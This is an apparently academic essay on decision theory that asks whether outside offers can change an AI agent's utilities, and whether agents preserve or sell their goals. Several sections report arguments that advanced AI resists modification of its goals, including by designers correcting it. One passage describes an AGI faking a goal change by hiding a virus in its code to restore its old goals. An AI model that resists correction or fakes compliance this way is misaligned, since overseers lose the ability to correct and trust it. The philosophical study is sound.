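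The constructivist can point to the representation theorems, which derive utilities from preferences without assuming anything else about the agent's psychology. The realist can reply that such utilities explain preferences poorly, because if "choosing B has the higher expected utility" only restates that the agent prefers choosing B, it cannot be the reason for that preference. Similarly, Thoma reports that most philosophers reject revealed preference, partly because a preference that consists in a choice cannot explain that choice.

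Constructivists also have to say that an agent has no utilities if its preferences break the theory's conditions. Many people's preferences break them in Allais's problem about sums of money, yet these people presumably want some things more than others. A constructivist could not state Razdan's conclusion about them, since they would have no utility function for an outsider to redefine.

If the constructivists are right, Razdan's second step is true, but his argument still fails at the first step. The utility function summarises all of the agent's preferences among prospects. The offer doesn't change those preferences, so it doesn't change the utility function either.

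If the realists are right, the second step is also false. Preferences are then evidence about utilities, but a change in an agent's beliefs or decision rule could change its preferences among acts while its desires stayed the same.

Constructivists and realists would disagree about other cases, such as a drug that reversed all of someone's preferences among prospects but left the strength of her desires unchanged. A constructivist would say that the drug had given her a new utility function, while a realist would say that she was no longer acting on her desires. Razdan's inference would be sound for the constructivist in this case. But the stranger's promise changes much less than the drug does, because the agent still prefers A to B whenever those are the two things it can have.

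The economist and philosopher John Broome interprets utilities differently, as measures of how good outcomes objectively are. An offer could hardly redefine utilities in this sense, because a stranger's promise does not affect whether A is better than B by itself.

### Control over what the agent does

Razdan could drop the claim about utilities and keep the worry behind it. He thinks a decision theory should serve the agent's own goals, and he fears that these offers turn the agent into someone else's puppet. That could happen even if the agent's utility function stayed the same.

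Suppose one stranger can attach a promise to every option the agent has. As in the example with three options, he can choose an expected utility for each one and set his promises to produce it. (A promise cannot lower an option's value, but raising all the others has the same effect.) The agent then chooses exactly as it would if the stranger's numbers were its own utilities. Its original utilities no longer affect which option it picks, because the stranger has allowed for them in setting his promises. The agent's utility function has not changed, but that would be little reassurance to someone who had put the agent in charge of a bank account.

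This is the best case for Razdan's conclusion, and it shows that the stranger can have a great deal of control. But that control depends on the stranger covering every option, on the agent's credence in his promises staying the same, and on nobody else making a better offer. An agent with a rewritten utility function would keep choosing B even if none of these conditions held.

The two agents also differ in how they treat information. Suppose the agent with its original utilities could find out whether the promise of 8 million for B was honest before it chose. It would almost certainly learn that the promise was empty and choose A. If the promise turned out to be honest, it would choose B. The expected utility of checking first is

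0.999999 × 10 + 0.000001 × 8,000,004 = 17.999994

Without checking whether the stranger is lying, the first agent can expect 12 at best, so it would give up almost 6 units of utility to find out. The agent whose utility for B has risen to 12 would give up nothing, because it would choose B whatever it learned. The first agent has its own reason to expose the stranger, and once it knows he is lying, it goes back to choosing A. Somebody would have to change the second agent's utilities back to make it choose A again without offering it anything.

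This difference also affects Razdan's appeal to preference stability. He points out that an agent designed to maximise a particular utility function has an instrumental reason to stop anyone from changing it, since a future version with different preferences would no longer pursue the original goals. He argues that the stranger's method gets around this protection and lets outsiders "reprogram the agent through deceptive offers". But an agent that accepts the promise still has the same goals the next day, so protecting its utility function is not a reason to refuse the promise, though it might be a reason to refuse a reward for changing its goals.

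By its own estimate, the agent is still pursuing its goals. It expects a utility of 12 from B and 10 from A, although choosing B will almost certainly give it 4. If we think it should refuse, we have to fault its credence in the promise, its decision rule, or utilities that allow so large a reward. Protecting its utility function from alteration would not be enough, because the stranger can control what the agent does without changing that function.

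## What has to stay the same for preferences to count as stable?

Razdan wants artificial agents to have "preference stability", and he treats the stranger's offers as an attack on it. The phrase can mean at least four things.

- Outcome stability: the agent's utilities for fully described outcomes stay the same, apart from a change of zero or unit. To test for it, we ask the agent to rank the same fully described prospects before and after some event and compare its answers.
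- Choice stability: offers that the agent has almost no reason to believe do not reverse its ranking of acts. To test for it, we attach such an offer to an option the agent rejects and see whether it still rejects it.
- Freedom from exploitation: the agent would not accept any series of trades that it knew about in advance and that was certain to leave it worse off, by its own utilities, than refusing them. To test for it, we look for such a series.
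- Goal preservation: the agent declines or prevents changes to its own utility function. To test for it, we offer to change the function, with no reward attached, and see whether the agent lets us.

An agent can have one of these properties without another. An expected-utility maximiser that has unbounded utilities and gives in to the stranger has outcome stability but not choice stability. Another agent might have choice stability but not outcome stability, if it rejects every unlikely promise but prefers A on Monday and B on Tuesday. An agent that always prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X never changes its preferences, but a trader can keep taking its money. Strictly speaking, this agent has no utilities to keep stable, because no utility function represents circular preferences. And an agent might refuse every proposed edit to its utility function but still lose its old preferences after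 a head injury.

### Four ways to make an agent choose B

Suppose again that the agent values A at 10 and B at 4. In each of these cases, it ends up choosing B.

| Case | Why the agent chooses B | What the case breaks |
|---|---|---|
| An honest wage | It is 99% sure that B comes with a wage worth 7 | Nothing |
| An unbelieved promise | It sees a one-in-a-million chance of 8 million | Choice stability |
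| A lie about what B contains | It is 95% sure that B contains something worth 12 | Nothing |
| A direct edit | Somebody has raised its utility for B to 12 | Outcome stability, and goal preservation if the agent allowed the edit |

The wage is compatible with choice stability because the agent has good reason to believe the shopkeeper. If the definition covered every offer, an agent with choice stability could never take a job it wouldn't do unpaid. The definition doesn't specify how low a credence must be before the agent has "almost no reason" to believe an offer, so a promise with a one-in-fifty chance of being kept might or might not qualify.

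An agent with all four kinds of stability can still fall for a believable lie. A seller tells the agent that box B holds a watch it would value at 12, and the agent trusts him. Its expected utility for B is then 0.95 × 12 + 0.05 × 4 = 11.6, so it takes the box and finds the thing worth 4. The agent was misinformed, but it still prefers the watch to A, and A to what it got. Choice stability doesn't apply because the promise was believable. The agent also didn't accept a series of trades knowing what was coming, since the seller knew something it did not. It needs better evidence to avoid being deceived.

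The edit is the only case in which the agent's utilities change. Whether it also shows a lack of goal preservation depends on how it happened, because somebody may have overpowered an agent that would have done anything to prevent it.

### When are two outcomes the same?

Suppose somebody raises the agent's utility for B from 4 to 12 at noon on Tuesday. A stubborn observer could deny that the agent's utility function has changed, saying that it always assigned 4 to B before that noon and 12 to B after it, and that only the time has changed.

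An agent with circular preferences can use the same trick to deny that its preferences are circular. The trick works for any behaviour, as Bales (2023) explains in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* We can assign a positive utility to everything an agent does and zero to everything else, and then whatever it does maximises its expected utility. If we allow descriptions this fine, every agent has outcome stability, so we learn nothing about a particular agent by being told that it has this property.

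We can answer the stubborn observer by asking the agent to choose in advance. On Monday, it can commit to either A or B for Tuesday afternoon. If it had always valued B on Tuesday afternoon at 12, it would commit to B. The agent in the example would commit to A, because on Monday it values B at 4 no matter when it gets B. But the observer can add the time of the choice to the description, so that "B on Tuesday afternoon, chosen on Monday" differs from "B on Tuesday afternoon, chosen on Tuesday". No further question can refute him, because he can always include the question itself in the description.

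As Filipović explains in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Broome warned that if we redescribe outcomes to rescue requirements such as transitivity, those requirements could end up ruling nothing out. His rule that outcomes differ only where the difference could justify a preference is also a reply to the stubborn observer. Neither the time on the clock nor the moment of choosing by itself justifies wanting B more. "B before noon" and "B after noon" are therefore the same outcome, and the edit changed that outcome's utility.

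To apply Broome's rule, we have to decide which preferences are justified. Many decision theorists would rather not. As Thoma (2017) notes in *Advice for the Steady*, most of them take their theory to be about choosing good means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. Bales suggests that we can avoid judging an agent's ends by using what we know about the agent to restrict the utility functions we attribute to it. For example, if we have reason to think its utility function is simple, we should doubt that it has a special clause for noon on Tuesday. This only works for agents we already know something about.

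Amartya Sen's examples of choice that depends on the menu raise the same issue. A guest offered a small or a medium slice of cake takes the small one, because he thinks it rude to take the largest. When the host adds a large slice, he takes the medium one. Someone who recorded only the sizes would conclude that the guest had reversed his preference because of a slice he didn't take. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) argues that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Once we know about the guest's manners, we can distinguish "a medium slice, taken politely" from "a medium slice, taken rudely". Broome's rule permits this distinction, since rudeness is a reason not to take a slice.

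Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, propose to treat tastes as stable over time and similar among people, and to explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices or incomes. One of their examples is Alfred Marshall's remark that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. They assume instead that his tastes stay the same and that he wants to appreciate music, which takes time and skill as a listener. Listening increases his skill. If a beginner needs three hours to get as much out of music as an experienced listener gets in one, practice lowers the price of appreciation in time, and people tend to consume more of something when its price falls.

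On this approach, the stranger's promise also raises the price of A. Before the promise, the agent gave up something worth 4 when it chose A, and now it gives up a prospect with an expected utility of 12. Stigler and Becker accept that they cannot prove their thesis directly, and they defend it by how much it can explain. That explanatory power is a good reason for an economist to look for hidden prices before blaming a change in tastes, but it is not evidence that tastes never change. The edit changed no price, so an economist who insisted on looking for a price change there would not find one.

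### Money pumps

A series of trades can exploit an agent even if its preferences never change. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives the example of a newly hired academic and a corrupt dean in 1955. The academic has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays a lot more. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship because it is more prestigious and pays only slightly less, and he prefers the full professorship to the associate professorship for the same reason. The dean takes a $20 bribe for each change of contract. After three changes, the academic has his original offer again and is $60 poorer.

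In a money-pump argument, an agent pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face. Gustafsson adds that the exploiter must not need to know anything the agent doesn't, because losing to someone better informed is not necessarily a sign of irrationality. He therefore uses sequences of trades that also work on agents with foresight.

He finds convincing money pumps against agents that violate completeness, transitivity or independence. For continuity, he finds only something close to one, which Bales calls quasi-exploitation. Suppose an agent will not accept any risk, however small, of a particular disaster to get a slightly better outcome. It will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of the disaster, and the same to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. The price stays the same while the benefit shrinks towards nothing, but the agent does not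 suffer a guaranteed loss, because each penny removes some risk.

The stranger also asks for a fixed sacrifice for a tiny chance of a benefit. But his target satisfies continuity, and it would refuse if the chance shrank and the reward did not grow. Gustafsson argues that agents who follow expected utility theory and use foresight avoid exploitation even in an infinite series of trades. The stranger's target therefore has both outcome stability and freedom from exploitation, but it still chooses B.

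### A thousand promises

Suppose a thousand strangers each promise the agent 8 million units for choosing B over A. Each stranger has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being honest, and utilities add up across choices. The agent accepts every offer.

| | Probability | Result, compared with always choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| Every promise is empty | about 99.9% | a loss of 6,000 |
| At least one stranger pays | about 0.1% | a gain of at least 7,994,000 |

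On average, the agent gains 2,000 units. It would have to accept about 693,000 promises to have an even chance of receiving a single reward, and by then it would have given up more than 4 million units.

By its own standards, our agent is not being exploited, even though a loss is so likely that this looks like a money pump. It would accept the thousand promises as a package because the package has an expected gain of 2,000 units. It knows that it will almost certainly lose 6,000 units, but it thinks the remaining 0.1% chance is worth the risk. The academic, by contrast, ends up worse off whatever happens, and he would have had no reason to accept the dean's three changes if he had seen them as a single deal.

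The promises might not be independent. If all thousand strangers claim to have the same magic powers, perhaps they are either all honest or all lying. The chance that anyone pays is then one in a million, but the total reward is 8 billion, so the expected gain is still 2,000. The agent has a 99.9999% chance of losing 6,000 units but should accept just as readily.

The strangers may know more than the agent does, because if they are all lying, they know that the agent will lose. Gustafsson does not let an exploiter rely on this sort of advantage. He mentions Briggs's suggestion that the exploiter should instead have to behave as the agent expects. The strangers come very close to doing so, since the agent was almost sure that each of them was lying, but it did not expect a sure loss.

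We can still say that the strangers take advantage of the agent in the ordinary sense, but we cannot show, as we could for the academic, that the agent does worse by its own standards.

### Would advanced AI avoid exploitation?

Some writers on AI predict that very capable systems will behave as if they maximised expected utility. They argue that any other system would be vulnerable to money pumps, and that the work and competition that make systems capable would remove this vulnerability. Bales doubts that capable systems would become entirely immune to money pumps.

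Bales points out that successful institutions can have circular preferences. Suppose a company's board consists of Alice, Bob and Carol and decides by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Companies operate under intense competition, yet many boards use majority voting, presumably because nobody exploits the circular preferences or because voting has other advantages. He does not treat the analogy as decisive.

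Bales's main argument is that the drawbacks of full immunity to money pumps probably outweigh the benefits. To pump a system, an exploiter has to know its preferences and have access to whatever it wants to trade. In practice, people who take advantage of others usually lie to them, threaten them or know more than they do, and a system with perfectly consistent preferences would still be vulnerable to all of this. Consistency also uses up effort that could go into other abilities, such as understanding financial markets, and exact expected-utility calculations become intractable when a system describes the world in enough detail. Bales finds it more plausible that development will push systems closer to expected-utility maximisation without making them fully immune, especially where exploitation is a serious risk.

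Complete immunity to money pumps would not protect a system from the stranger. If its utilities had no upper limit, the same pressure that removed its circular preferences could make it more likely to accept his promise.

Bales discusses a related offer, in which someone promises a system infinite value for £100. The system would have to ask whether paying was the best way to use £100 in pursuit of infinite value, and Bales thinks it probably would not be, partly because the person may be lying. This is a good reason to refuse if the system has a better use for the money, but it doesn't show that a finite promise would fail to persuade a system that has no better use for it.

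### Wanting to be stable

Decision theorists use money pumps to argue that every rational agent should have consistent preferences. Thoma argues that money pumps establish this only for agents that want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across contexts. In one of her examples, a person who cares about size, view and commute has to choose between three apartments.

| | Size | View | Commute |
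|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment P | third | second | first |
| Apartment Q | second | first | third |
| Apartment R | first | third | second |

Suppose someone is comparing three apartments, P, Q and R, by size, view and commute. Q beats P on size and view, R beats Q on size and commute, and P beats R on view and commute. If she prefers whichever apartment wins on most criteria, her preferences are circular. To make them consistent, she has to give up one of the three preferences, but what she wants from an apartment may not determine which one, because several consistent rankings could serve her desires equally well.

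Suppose she adopts the ranking R, Q, P, from best to worst, and trades P for Q, then Q for R. By the time the agency offers her P again for a $25 fee, she has switched to the ranking P, R, Q. She pays the fee and is back in the apartment she could have kept for free. Each ranking was consistent and fitted her desires, but switching between them cost her $25.

She could also have kept her circular preferences and avoided the loss by refusing the last trade, changing her disposition for that one occasion. So she can escape the money pump either by keeping to one consistent ranking or by having circular preferences that change at the right moments. Thoma argues that her desires about apartments give her no decisive reason to choose one over the other.

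A desire to be settled in her choices would give her a reason to keep the ranking she already has. A similar desire would stop her choice between P and Q from depending on whether the agency also offers R, if she does not take R. Thoma thinks such desires are neither strange nor uncommon. But instrumental rationality only requires people to take good means to what they want, so it cannot require anyone to want stability. Thoma extends the argument to choices under uncertainty, where expected utility theory relies on a condition much like independence. On her view, the core requirements of decision theory therefore bind only agents that want to be stable.

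Thoma considers the objection that people forget past offers and cannot foresee future ones. Someone who relies on changing her mind at the right moment might miss that moment, whereas a fixed ranking protects her even if she isn't paying attention. Thoma answers that this advantage disappears if the agent knows exactly which choices are coming, as the argument assumes. Real agents rarely know this, so the practical case for a fixed ranking is stronger for them than for the agent in Thoma's example.

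The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou takes a different approach to agents with disorderly preferences. As Thoma describes it, she evaluates a series of choices as a whole and requires that, barring surprises, the agent not end up in a worse category than it could have reached. This would rule out going from a good apartment to a terrible one through a series of trades, even if the person preferred each new apartment to the last. Many decision theorists would object that rationality constrains only an agent's attitudes at a single time.

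An agent can have the stability that Thoma describes and still accept the stranger's promise. An agent with this stability will choose A over plain B whenever those are the two options, and so will an expected-utility maximiser, even if it chooses B when B might come with a fortune. An agent might also want its choices to withstand promises it hardly believes. If its utilities have no upper limit, it can't satisfy that desire by maximising expected utility, so it has an instrumental reason to follow some other decision rule.

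## Can an agent be paid to change what it wants?

So far the stranger has offered rewards for choosing B, but he could instead offer one for wanting B, or for giving up the agent's present goals altogether. Taking a reward for an act doesn't change the agent's utilities, but taking one for adopting a new utility function does, so in that case an outside offer could do what Razdan describes. Whether the agent would accept depends on how strong a reason it has to preserve its goals.

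### Why an agent would usually keep its goals

The standard argument comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who claimed in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. His *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) illustrates this with a robot that wants only to win chess games. If someone tried to make it value checkers as well, the robot would resist, because valuing checkers would lead it to play less chess.

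Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the same tendency goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to promote its present final goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake, if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason now to prevent anyone from altering them. The argument does not cover subgoals, which an intelligent agent will change when it finds a better way to achieve its final goals. Bostrom thinks that for software this reason may be more fundamental than the reason to survive, because a program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops running, as long as another copy has the same goals.

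The argument depends on which goals the agent uses to judge the change. A paperclip maximiser, which cares only about how many paperclips exist, would decide whether to become a staple maximiser by asking which goal leads to more paperclips. The answer will usually be its current goal.

Both writers allow exceptions. A utility function takes up memory, so an agent might delete a part it will almost never use. It might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. It might adopt the goal of keeping its word, and want partners to see that it has, because they would otherwise refuse to deal with it. Other agents may also have preferences about what it wants, and it could have reason to satisfy them.

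In one of Omohundro's examples of this last kind, a system that has become very poor might accept payment for modifying its goals to promote a marketer's products. He also imagines a defeated military system that gives up some of its goals to avoid destruction, and a criminal system that adds respect for the law to its utility function to stay out of prison. These two are responding to threats, and they change their goals to keep part of what they wanted rather than lose all of it.

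Even without such exceptions, the argument may not guarantee that an agent will preserve its desires. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that if we pick an agent's desires at random, instrumental reasoning only biases it towards particular choices. Gallow does find a bias towards preserving desires, but for some agents in some situations, the same reasoning could favour changing them.

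### Paperclips for staples

Suppose a paperclip maximiser expects to make 100 paperclips over its lifetime. A buyer offers to make 1,000 paperclips if the agent verifiably becomes a staple maximiser, after which the agent would make no paperclips itself.

| | Paperclips the agent makes | Paperclips the buyer makes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Accept | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

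The agent cares about how many paperclips exist, not who makes them. Accepting is ten times as good as declining by its present utility function. It accepts because this is the best available way to get more paperclips, even though it has no reason to think staples are better and knows that its future self will not care about paperclips.

Changing its utility function is one of the agent's possible acts, and in this case it is the act that leads to the most paperclips. Keeping its goal and only behaving like a staple maximiser would produce fewer, because the buyer is paying for the change of goal and can check whether it has happened.

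So the argument for goal preservation establishes a default that a large enough offer can override. The agent would need to be offered at least as many paperclips as it would give up by changing. If it expected to make ten billion, the buyer's 1,000 would be far too few. This fits Omohundro's example, in which the system that sells its goals is poor and has little prospect of achieving them by itself.

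If the buyer might not deliver, it has to promise more paperclips, under the same reversal condition as any other offer. An agent that assigns probability p to receiving the paperclips accepts a promise of r paperclips when p × r is greater than 100. If the buyer promises 1,000, the agent has to think delivery is more than 10% likely. If the agent thinks the chance of delivery is one in a million, the buyer has to promise more than 100 million. An agent whose utility rises in proportion to the number of paperclips, without limit, would therefore sell its goals for a promise it hardly believes, if the promise is large enough.

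The paperclip maximiser would also have more to lose than an agent that chooses B because of an empty promise. That agent goes back to choosing A once it learns that the stranger lied. The former paperclip maximiser has no such reason to go back, because it now wants staples and doesn't count the buyer's failure to make any paperclips as a loss.

The agent should try to collect its payment before it changes, because afterwards it will not care whether the buyer keeps the bargain and will do nothing to enforce it. But paying in advance is risky for the buyer, since an agent that took 1,000 paperclips and kept its old goal would end up with 1,100. They could solve both problems by having a third party hold the payment and inspect the agent. A stranger with nothing to hand over would reject these terms, but an expected-utility maximiser with no better option would still accept his promise alone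 if the promised payment were large enough.

A fixed penalty for changing goals only raises the offer needed to make an agent change them. If the designer gives the change a disutility equal to the loss of a million paperclips, a buyer whom the agent trusts completely must offer just over 1,000,100 paperclips instead of just over 100. The agent would refuse every offer only if paperclips made after the change counted for so little that no number of them could make up for the change. An expected-utility maximiser can have preferences like these, but it no longer cares only about how many paperclips exist.

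### Changing goals to influence other agents

Most of the possible gains from a new utility function come from how other agents respond to it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, give three conditions that they think account for most cases in which an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would want to change its utility function:

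1. It expects to do better by its old utility function if it makes the change.
2. It cares how other agents will interact with it.
3. Other agents can observe its utility function, at least in part.

The paperclip-for-staples offer meets all three conditions. A system far more powerful than everyone else would probably not meet the second, because it would have little to gain from their cooperation.

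In one of their examples, Alice can be nice or mean to the AGI. The AGI promises to reward her for being nice, but once she has been nice, it gains nothing by giving the reward. Suppose her being nice is worth 10 to the AGI and giving the reward reduces that by 3. Alice foresees that the AGI would rather keep all 10 than reward her and have 7, so she is mean and the AGI gets nothing. If the AGI visibly gives itself a disutility of 5 for breaking a promise, it will prefer to reward her. Alice can then count on the reward, so she is nice, and the AGI ends up with 7 by its original utility function.

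The same change can make threats credible. Carrying out a threat usually harms the agent that made it and brings no benefit, but an agent that visibly wants revenge would do it anyway, so others may leave it alone. In negotiations over $100, an agent that would hate to receive less than $80 can probably get $80, but if both sides have changed themselves in this way, they can't agree and get nothing.

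An AGI could also discourage blackmail by publicly changing its preferences so that it hates giving in. Miller and colleagues point out that it would first have to define blackmail. The definition should leave the AGI willing to buy things, so it shouldn't cover a barista who won't hand over a latte without payment, but a negotiator who insists on $80 looks rather like a blackmailer. A separate question is whether an agent could adopt a policy of refusing threats without changing its utilities.

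They suggest that an AGI might change its utility function to become immune to Pascal's mugging as well. This is more plausible for threats than for promises. A threat makes the agent worse off by its own estimate, so it benefits if it can deter threats. The stranger's promise raises its expected utility, so it has no reason to edit itself to reject such promises. Even with threats, the edit helps only if the mugger can see it and would then stay away.

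A different approach lets the threats come but gives them a harmless target. Writers on threats between AI systems, among them Tobias Baumann, call such a target a surrogate goal. Suppose a blackmailer demands 10 paperclips and threatens to burn down a factory that would have made 100. The agent gives in four times out of five, and when it refuses the blackmailer carries out the threat. The agent's expected loss is then

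0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28

Now suppose the agent comes to care very slightly more about preventing a particular useless statue from being built than about protecting the factory. If building the statue is no harder than burning the factory, the blackmailer will threaten to build it instead. The agent still gives in about four times out of five, but it loses no paperclips when it refuses. Its expected loss, measured by its original utility function, falls to about 8.

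The agent must really mind the statue. If it only pretends and the blackmailer finds out, he will go back to threatening the factory. It must also not give in much more often than before, or the extra payments will cancel the benefit. A surrogate goal does not stop the agent from paying, so it would do little against a mugger whose threats the agent hardly believes but pays to avoid. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser that goes further and visibly comes to hate green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, and these count as good under its original utility function.

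A series of changes to an agent's goals can defeat its original goals even if each change is an improvement by the goals it has at the time. In another of their stories, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each comes to value both products equally. The two then meet a powerful third AGI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. By their new shared utility function, the extra thumbtacks from cooperation outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The paperclip maximiser has consented to both changes and now wants to get rid of paperclips.

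The AGI could have prevented this by adding a clause to the first change that allowed further changes only if they were also improvements by its original utility function. But its ally wants assurance that the AGI's new fondness for thumbtacks will last, and might trust it less if its old goals could still control later changes. Trust is hard to establish anyway, because an AGI that could fake a change would do better than one that really changed. For instance, it might hide a virus near its own code to restore its old goals later. The changed AGI would not want this to happen, so Miller and colleagues expect it to spend resources searching for such a virus.

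Miller and colleagues draw their strongest conclusion about what they call hyper-competitive environments. In these, many AGIs compete for the resources they need to survive, all have the same technology, the slightest disadvantage is fatal, and they do not coordinate to limit the competition. If giving more weight to pleasing potential allies brings in more resources, any AGI that holds back will die. The survivors will devote nearly all of their utility functions to influencing others, and they may all end up with nearly the same function. This conclusion depends on all four conditions, and Miller and colleagues are unsure whether AGIs would fail to coordinate, since a binding agreement on how much of their goals to give up would leave all of them better off.

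They present these cases as a challenge to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. In the strong version, this is true in every environment, while in the weak version, each combination is possible in at least one environment. An AGI clever enough to see the advantages of a new goal, and to prove that it had adopted one, might not remain a paperclip maximiser in a world full of rich buyers. That would be a counterexample to the strong version only, because the same AGI might keep its goal for ever if it had no one to trade with.

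### Can an agent want something because it will be paid to?

In all these cases the agent can edit its utility function directly. People mostly cannot, and philosophers have doubted whether anyone can adopt an attitude just because someone offers a reward for it.

The best-known example is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, from 1983. An eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but have no lasting effects. He will give you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. The money will be in your account hours before you are due to drink the toxin, and you are free to change your mind after receiving it.

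Say the money is worth 100 to you and the illness would subtract 10. The best result would be to form the intention, collect the money and not drink the toxin, for a total of 100. But you can foresee that tomorrow afternoon you will have no reason to drink, because by then you will either have the money or not. Kavka concluded that a rational person who knows he will not drink the toxin cannot intend to drink it, however much he would like the million dollars. David Gauthier disagreed. He thought it could be rational to form the intention and then drink the toxin, for a total of 90.

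The million dollars gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it. Philosophers discuss this gap as the wrong-kind-of-reason problem. Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen raised it in 2004 against the view that something is valuable if we have reason to favour it. If a demon threatens to torture us unless we admire him, we have a strong reason to admire him, but the threat does not make him admirable. On Pamela Hieronymi's account, intending to drink the toxin settles the question of whether to drink it, so only considerations that bear on that question can directly support the intention. The million dollars bears on whether it would be good to have the intention.

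Suppose the stranger now promises the agent a fortune for preferring B to A, whichever of them it ends up with. The fortune depends on the preference, not on getting B, so it does not make B any better. An agent that forms its preferences only by considering what A and B are like will still prefer A. It may wish that it preferred B, but it cannot acquire that preference by thinking about the reward.

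An agent that cannot adopt a preference just because it is paid to could still bring the preference about indirectly. Pascal knew that his readers could not start to believe in God just because belief would benefit them. He advised them to act as believers do, by taking holy water and having masses said, and to let belief follow. Taking holy water is an act, so a reward for the belief it produces is an ordinary reason to do it.

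Self-editing is a quicker way to do the same thing. The agent only has to decide whether to edit its own code, and the reward bears directly on that decision, so it does not have to be persuaded that B is better. It could deal with Kavka's billionaire in the same way. At eleven o'clock it gives itself a desire to drink the toxin that is slightly stronger than its aversion to being ill. At midnight it sincerely intends to drink, and the next afternoon it does. It ends up with 90 by its original utilities, the same result as Gauthier's, but reaches it by changing what it wants.

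It cannot easily get the full 100. If it sets the new desire to expire at one in the morning and remembers doing so, it will know at midnight that it is not going to drink, and Kavka's problem returns. It would have to hide the expiry from itself, like the AGI with the virus. So an agent that can rewrite itself escapes the puzzle, but only by actually drinking the toxin. The agent must also be able to edit its desires. For a person, or a program without access to its own code, an offer to pay for a preference may fail where an offer to pay for an act would succeed.

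### The timing problem

Some philosophers reject the default and hold that an agent could drop its goals in exchange for nothing without being irrational. The dispute is about instrumental rationality, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rationality, instrumental* (2012) describes as taking necessary and effective means to our ends. Someone who decides to give up smoking should stop buying cigarettes, but if she later abandons the decision, she no longer has that reason not to buy them.

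In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) apply this thought to goal preservation. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. Omohundro and Bostrom appeal only to means-rationality. But Southan et al. argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has. Before the change, the agent has the goal and has not yet failed to achieve it, and after the change the agent no longer has that goal.

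A critic on the online forum LessWrong replied with a simplified version of an example from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. According to the timing argument, she is not irrational if she doesn't press it, because she paints on the first day, when she has the goal, and stops on the second, when she no longer has it. The critic thinks she goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and knows that pressing the button is necessary to get one.

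Southan and colleagues anticipate this as the "delay objection". They accept that an agent would normally be irrational to deprive itself now of means it will need later. They make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because an agent that has given up the goal will no longer have it when the failure occurs. The critic answers that means-rationality is about taking the necessary means, and an agent can neglect those long before it fails to achieve its goal.

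The critic has the better case if the agent follows expected utility theory. On the first day, Marian chooses between an act that leads to a blue wall and one that does not, and her present utilities favour the blue wall. The theory makes no exception for outcomes she will have stopped caring about by the time they occur. People leave money to their grandchildren on the same principle. The paper's exception would need a weaker standard, on which an agent need only serve each goal while it has that goal.

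In the discussion, Southan agrees that keeping a goal is usually useful for achieving it and can be instrumentally rational. He claims only that abandoning the goal is not irrational. He does not predict that AI systems will abandon their goals, and he allows that they might keep them for other reasons, for instance because we build them to resemble us. If he is right, a paperclip maximiser may still demand 1,000 paperclips before it agrees to become a staple maximiser, but it would not violate means-rationality by switching for nothing in return.

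### Which agents preserve their utility functions?

Another participant in that discussion suggested that the two sides have different agents in mind. One kind judges every future state by its current values, and the other judges each state by the values it will have at that time. Everitt, Filan and colleagues had already worked out mathematically how agents like these behave in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016).

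In their model, an agent acts in a series of steps. At each step it chooses both an act in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step, and after each act it receives an observation. It can give itself any utility function at any time. They compare three ways of calculating expected utility:

- A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have then.
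- An ignorant agent judges the future by its current utility function, but it assumes that its current policy will go on choosing its acts whatever change it makes.
- A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, and it takes into account that a changed self would act differently.

Their example is a program whose designer wants it to win at chess. A bug in the text interface lets it submit a command that makes it assign the maximum utility of 1 to everything. For illustration, suppose it wins 60% of its games if it cares about winning and 10% if it does not, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth 0. Each game counts for 1% less than the one before, so winning every game forever has a total utility of 100. The table shows how each agent would value its future from the next game on.

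| Agent | Keep the goal | Submit the command | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 60 | 100 | submits the command |
| Ignorant | 60 | 60 | may do either |
| Realistic | 60 | 10 | keeps the goal |

Everitt and colleagues prove a general result for each agent. A hedonistic agent always does best by switching to a utility function that gives everything the highest value. An ignorant agent is indifferent between modifications, so it may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version of it will also act optimally by the original utility function, in the situations it actually reaches. It may still modify itself, for example to compute faster, but only in ways that don't set back its original goals. Designers don't need to add a penalty for self-modification to get this result.

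Omohundro's argument therefore assumes that the agent can foresee how a change would affect its behaviour and that it judges the results by its present goals. Such an agent will also resist designers who gave it the wrong utility function and want to correct it. The proof does not cover changes made by someone else, because in the model no one but the agent can change it.

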